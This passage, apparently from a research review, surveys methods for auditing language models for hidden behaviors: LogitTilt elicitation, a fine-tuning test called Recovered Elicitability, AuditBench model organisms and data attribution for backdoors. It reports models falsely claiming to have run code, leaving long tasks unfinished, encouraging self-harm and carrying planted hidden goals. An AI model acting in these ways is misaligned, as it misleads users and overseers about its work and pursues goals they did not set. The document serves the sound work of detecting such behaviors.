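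One test measured encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B in 100 simulated conversations, with a judge's scores converted to percentages. Keeping the best of eight ordinary attempts at each conversation gave an average of 51 percent. With the same computing time, LogitTilt raised the average to 99.5 percent when the audited model itself supplied the second set of probabilities. The average was only 68 percent when a smaller sibling supplied them, and 59 percent when they came from a version of the audited model with its refusals removed.

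The signal weakens if the model refuses even when instructed to misbehave. Skapars and Manino suggest this as a reason no method got Google's Gemma-4-E4B above 50 percent for the same behavior.

A more serious problem is that almost any model can act out a behavior it wasn't trained to have. Combining LogitTilt with a method that improves the simulated user's messages produced several conversations with the maximum score for each of 32 pairings of a model and a behavior, including an unprompted fixation on goblins. Finding one such conversation therefore doesn't show that the model is unusual or that anyone trained it to act that way.

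Skapars and Manino's best defense is that the model could plausibly have written these answers anyway. LogitTilt normally excludes tokens that the ordinary model gives a probability below 1 in 10,000. In six pairings, they also sampled ordinary answers to the same messages until the best scored as well as a single LogitTilt answer. This took 11 to 898 attempts per message, with a median of 48.5. That should worry a hospital with thousands of users, but the developer cannot tell from it whether fine-tuning caused the behavior.

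### The same model on other behaviors

Kane and colleagues propose a test based on how easily a model learns. They fine-tune it on blatant examples of a behavior while allowing only a small part of it to change. A model that already has the behavior in some situations should need less change to show it everywhere. The procedure is as follows:

1. The auditor collects a few hundred examples of the behavior, without any trigger.
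2. The auditor fine-tunes the suspect on them for 100 steps, updating only a randomly chosen fraction p of the trainable parameters. For larger models, these are the parameters of a LoRA adapter.
3. A judge scores the model's answers to new prompts every few steps.
4. The auditor repeats the training with all the trainable parameters.

The result is a ratio called Recovered Elicitability:

R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training everything)

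Dividing by the score from full training accounts for behaviors that never reach a high score. The choice of p matters because with too few parameters no model learns anything, and with too many every model learns the behavior.

To see whether the test works on a behavior that nobody planted, the researchers needed a model already known to have one. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) had used automated searches to catalog more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behavior in language models. The searches found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it did not run. They found no prompts that make the model lash out at users after about a million attempts, and none that make it recommend hard drugs after about 920,000.

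Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.6 scored at most 1 out of 100 for each of the three behaviors on Kane and colleagues' test prompts. The table shows the ratio after they trained small fractions of the adapter.

| Behavior | 5% trained | First fraction with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated code execution | 0.64 | 5% or less |
| Lashing out | 0.00 | 10% (ratio 0.24) |
| Recommending hard drugs | 0.00 | 15% (ratio 0.11) |

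The 95 percent interval for 0.64 runs from 0.50 to 0.78, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The two control behaviors that serve as the baseline here could be contaminated too. If Qwen3.6 had a hidden tendency to lash out, it might also learn that behavior quickly, and fabricated execution would no longer stand out. This is less of a problem than a contaminated reference model because the auditor sees a separate ratio for each behavior and can easily add more controls. A test of Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress after several failed attempts at a puzzle, used answering in Greek and constantly mentioning birds as controls. With 5 percent of the adapter trained, the ratio was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both controls.

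The Gemma figure is inflated because the model already scored 15 for distress before training. It scored 35 with 5 percent of the adapter trained and 39 with all of it trained, so the ratio would have been 0.38 (15/39) with no training. Measuring only the improvement gives (35 − 15)/(39 − 15) = 0.83, which is still far above the controls.

The possibility that some behaviors are simply easier to learn is harder to rule out. Kane and colleagues saw this with five model organisms, each trained to have a different hidden behavior. Four of them learned their own behavior almost as well with 5 percent of the parameters trained as with full training. The fifth model's behavior was leaving long tasks unfinished, which neither it nor the other four learned well. An auditor relying on that result would have missed the fifth model's hidden behavior.

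Qwen3.6 may similarly have resisted recommending drugs because of its safety training, whereas claiming to have run code departs less from an ordinary answer. Another difference is that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the training examples of fabricated execution, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the rest.

#### Using other models as controls

Training a second model on the same examples would show whether the behavior is easy to learn. Kane and colleagues did this for Gemma's distress, using Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which are not known to have it. Training 15 to 25 percent of the adapter made Gemma as distressed as full training did, but it was not enough for the other two models.

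They also trained seven *AuditBench* models and Qwen3-14B, the model from which the seven were fine-tuned, on examples related to each hidden behavior but not identical to it. For a model that is skeptical of AI laws, the examples showed an assistant dismissing safety checks and urging rapid deployment. All seven models learned their examples more readily than Qwen3-14B did. The difference was clearest when 10 to 20 percent of the adapter was trained.

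These seven were the survivors of a selection from 13. Under criteria that the researchers had registered in advance, a model had to meet two conditions before any of this training:

- It showed its hidden behavior in more than 50 percent of its answers to prompts containing the trigger.
- Its rate exceeded Qwen3-14B's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval.

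The six excluded models were meant to flatter users, defer to users' mistakes, promote themselves, favor Russia's interests, write reward functions that an AI could exploit, and plant messages about AI welfare in training data.

The selection makes sense for a first test, since it is hard to evaluate a detection method on a model that barely shows its behavior. But it excludes subtle behaviors and contaminated reference models. A model that flatters users in 90 percent of its answers would fail the second condition if Qwen3-14B did so in 75 percent. Both models might then learn flattery quickly, and the difference between them could disappear. The study therefore provides no evidence about how the method performs when the control model has much of the behavior.

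Even for models that pass the selection, seven successes out of seven are consistent with a true success rate as low as 65 percent. Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm.

An auditor could combine the two kinds of control. If a second model also scored about 0.6 for fabricated execution and zero for the other behaviors, then either fabricated execution is easy to learn or both models already have it, and the auditor could not tell which from the ratios. A low score for fabricated execution from the second model would be more informative, because it would show that not every model learns the behavior easily.

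The method needs fairly little compute. Each run on the small model organisms took 14 to 89 minutes on one GPU. However, the auditor needs a set of examples for every suspected behavior, and cannot identify the trigger from a positive result.

### A reference trained without the suspected source

A developer can also train a matched control without whatever might have caused the behavior. OpenAI traced its models' tendency to mention goblins to a reward, then removed that reward and filtered out training data containing words for such creatures. A copy of GPT-5.5 trained this way would be a useful reference for the original, but OpenAI knew what to remove only because it had already noticed the behavior.

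Data attribution can help find the source of a hidden behavior by estimating how much each training example contributed to it. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested this on models trained with false facts, such as text in which Canada replaced Italy. Removing the ten most influential examples for each name and retraining made the models repeat the false facts less often. The developer doesn't have to suspect a particular dataset, but does need an instance of the behavior to trace.

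The rankings can also be poor. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested whether several attribution methods could find the training examples that caused a backdoor. In one test, about a third of the examples that a standard method ranked in its top 5 percent were poisoned, compared with 11 percent for a random ranking. If 11 percent of all the data were poisoned, removing that top 5 percent would remove only about 15 percent of the poisoned examples. A model retrained on the rest could easily still have the backdoor.

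A developer who doesn't suspect a particular dataset could retrain the model with groups of datasets removed. If one of 16 datasets is responsible, four retrained models are enough to find it, because each one halves the number of candidates. The method fails when two datasets can each produce the behavior, since removing one leaves the other. It also requires a way to measure the behavior.

How practical retraining is depends on which stage of training the developer has to repeat. Kane and colleagues trained each of their small controls in 80 to 150 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, four rounds with five repeats each would take at most 50 hours. Repeating a large model's pretraining is rarely practical.

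A constructed reference is most useful when the developer distrusts a dataset but doesn't know what the model learned from it. The developer can retrain without that dataset, then look for its effects using any method for comparing models. When the developer already knows the behavior, the reference mainly shows where the behavior came from.

The new reference can still get the behavior from its base model or the remaining data. The developer can draw conclusions from it only on prompts where the original suspect model showed the behavior. If the new reference also shows the behavior on those prompts, the suspected source was not the only cause, and the developer can look at an earlier stage. If it does not, the base model and the remaining data were probably not enough to produce the behavior on those prompts.
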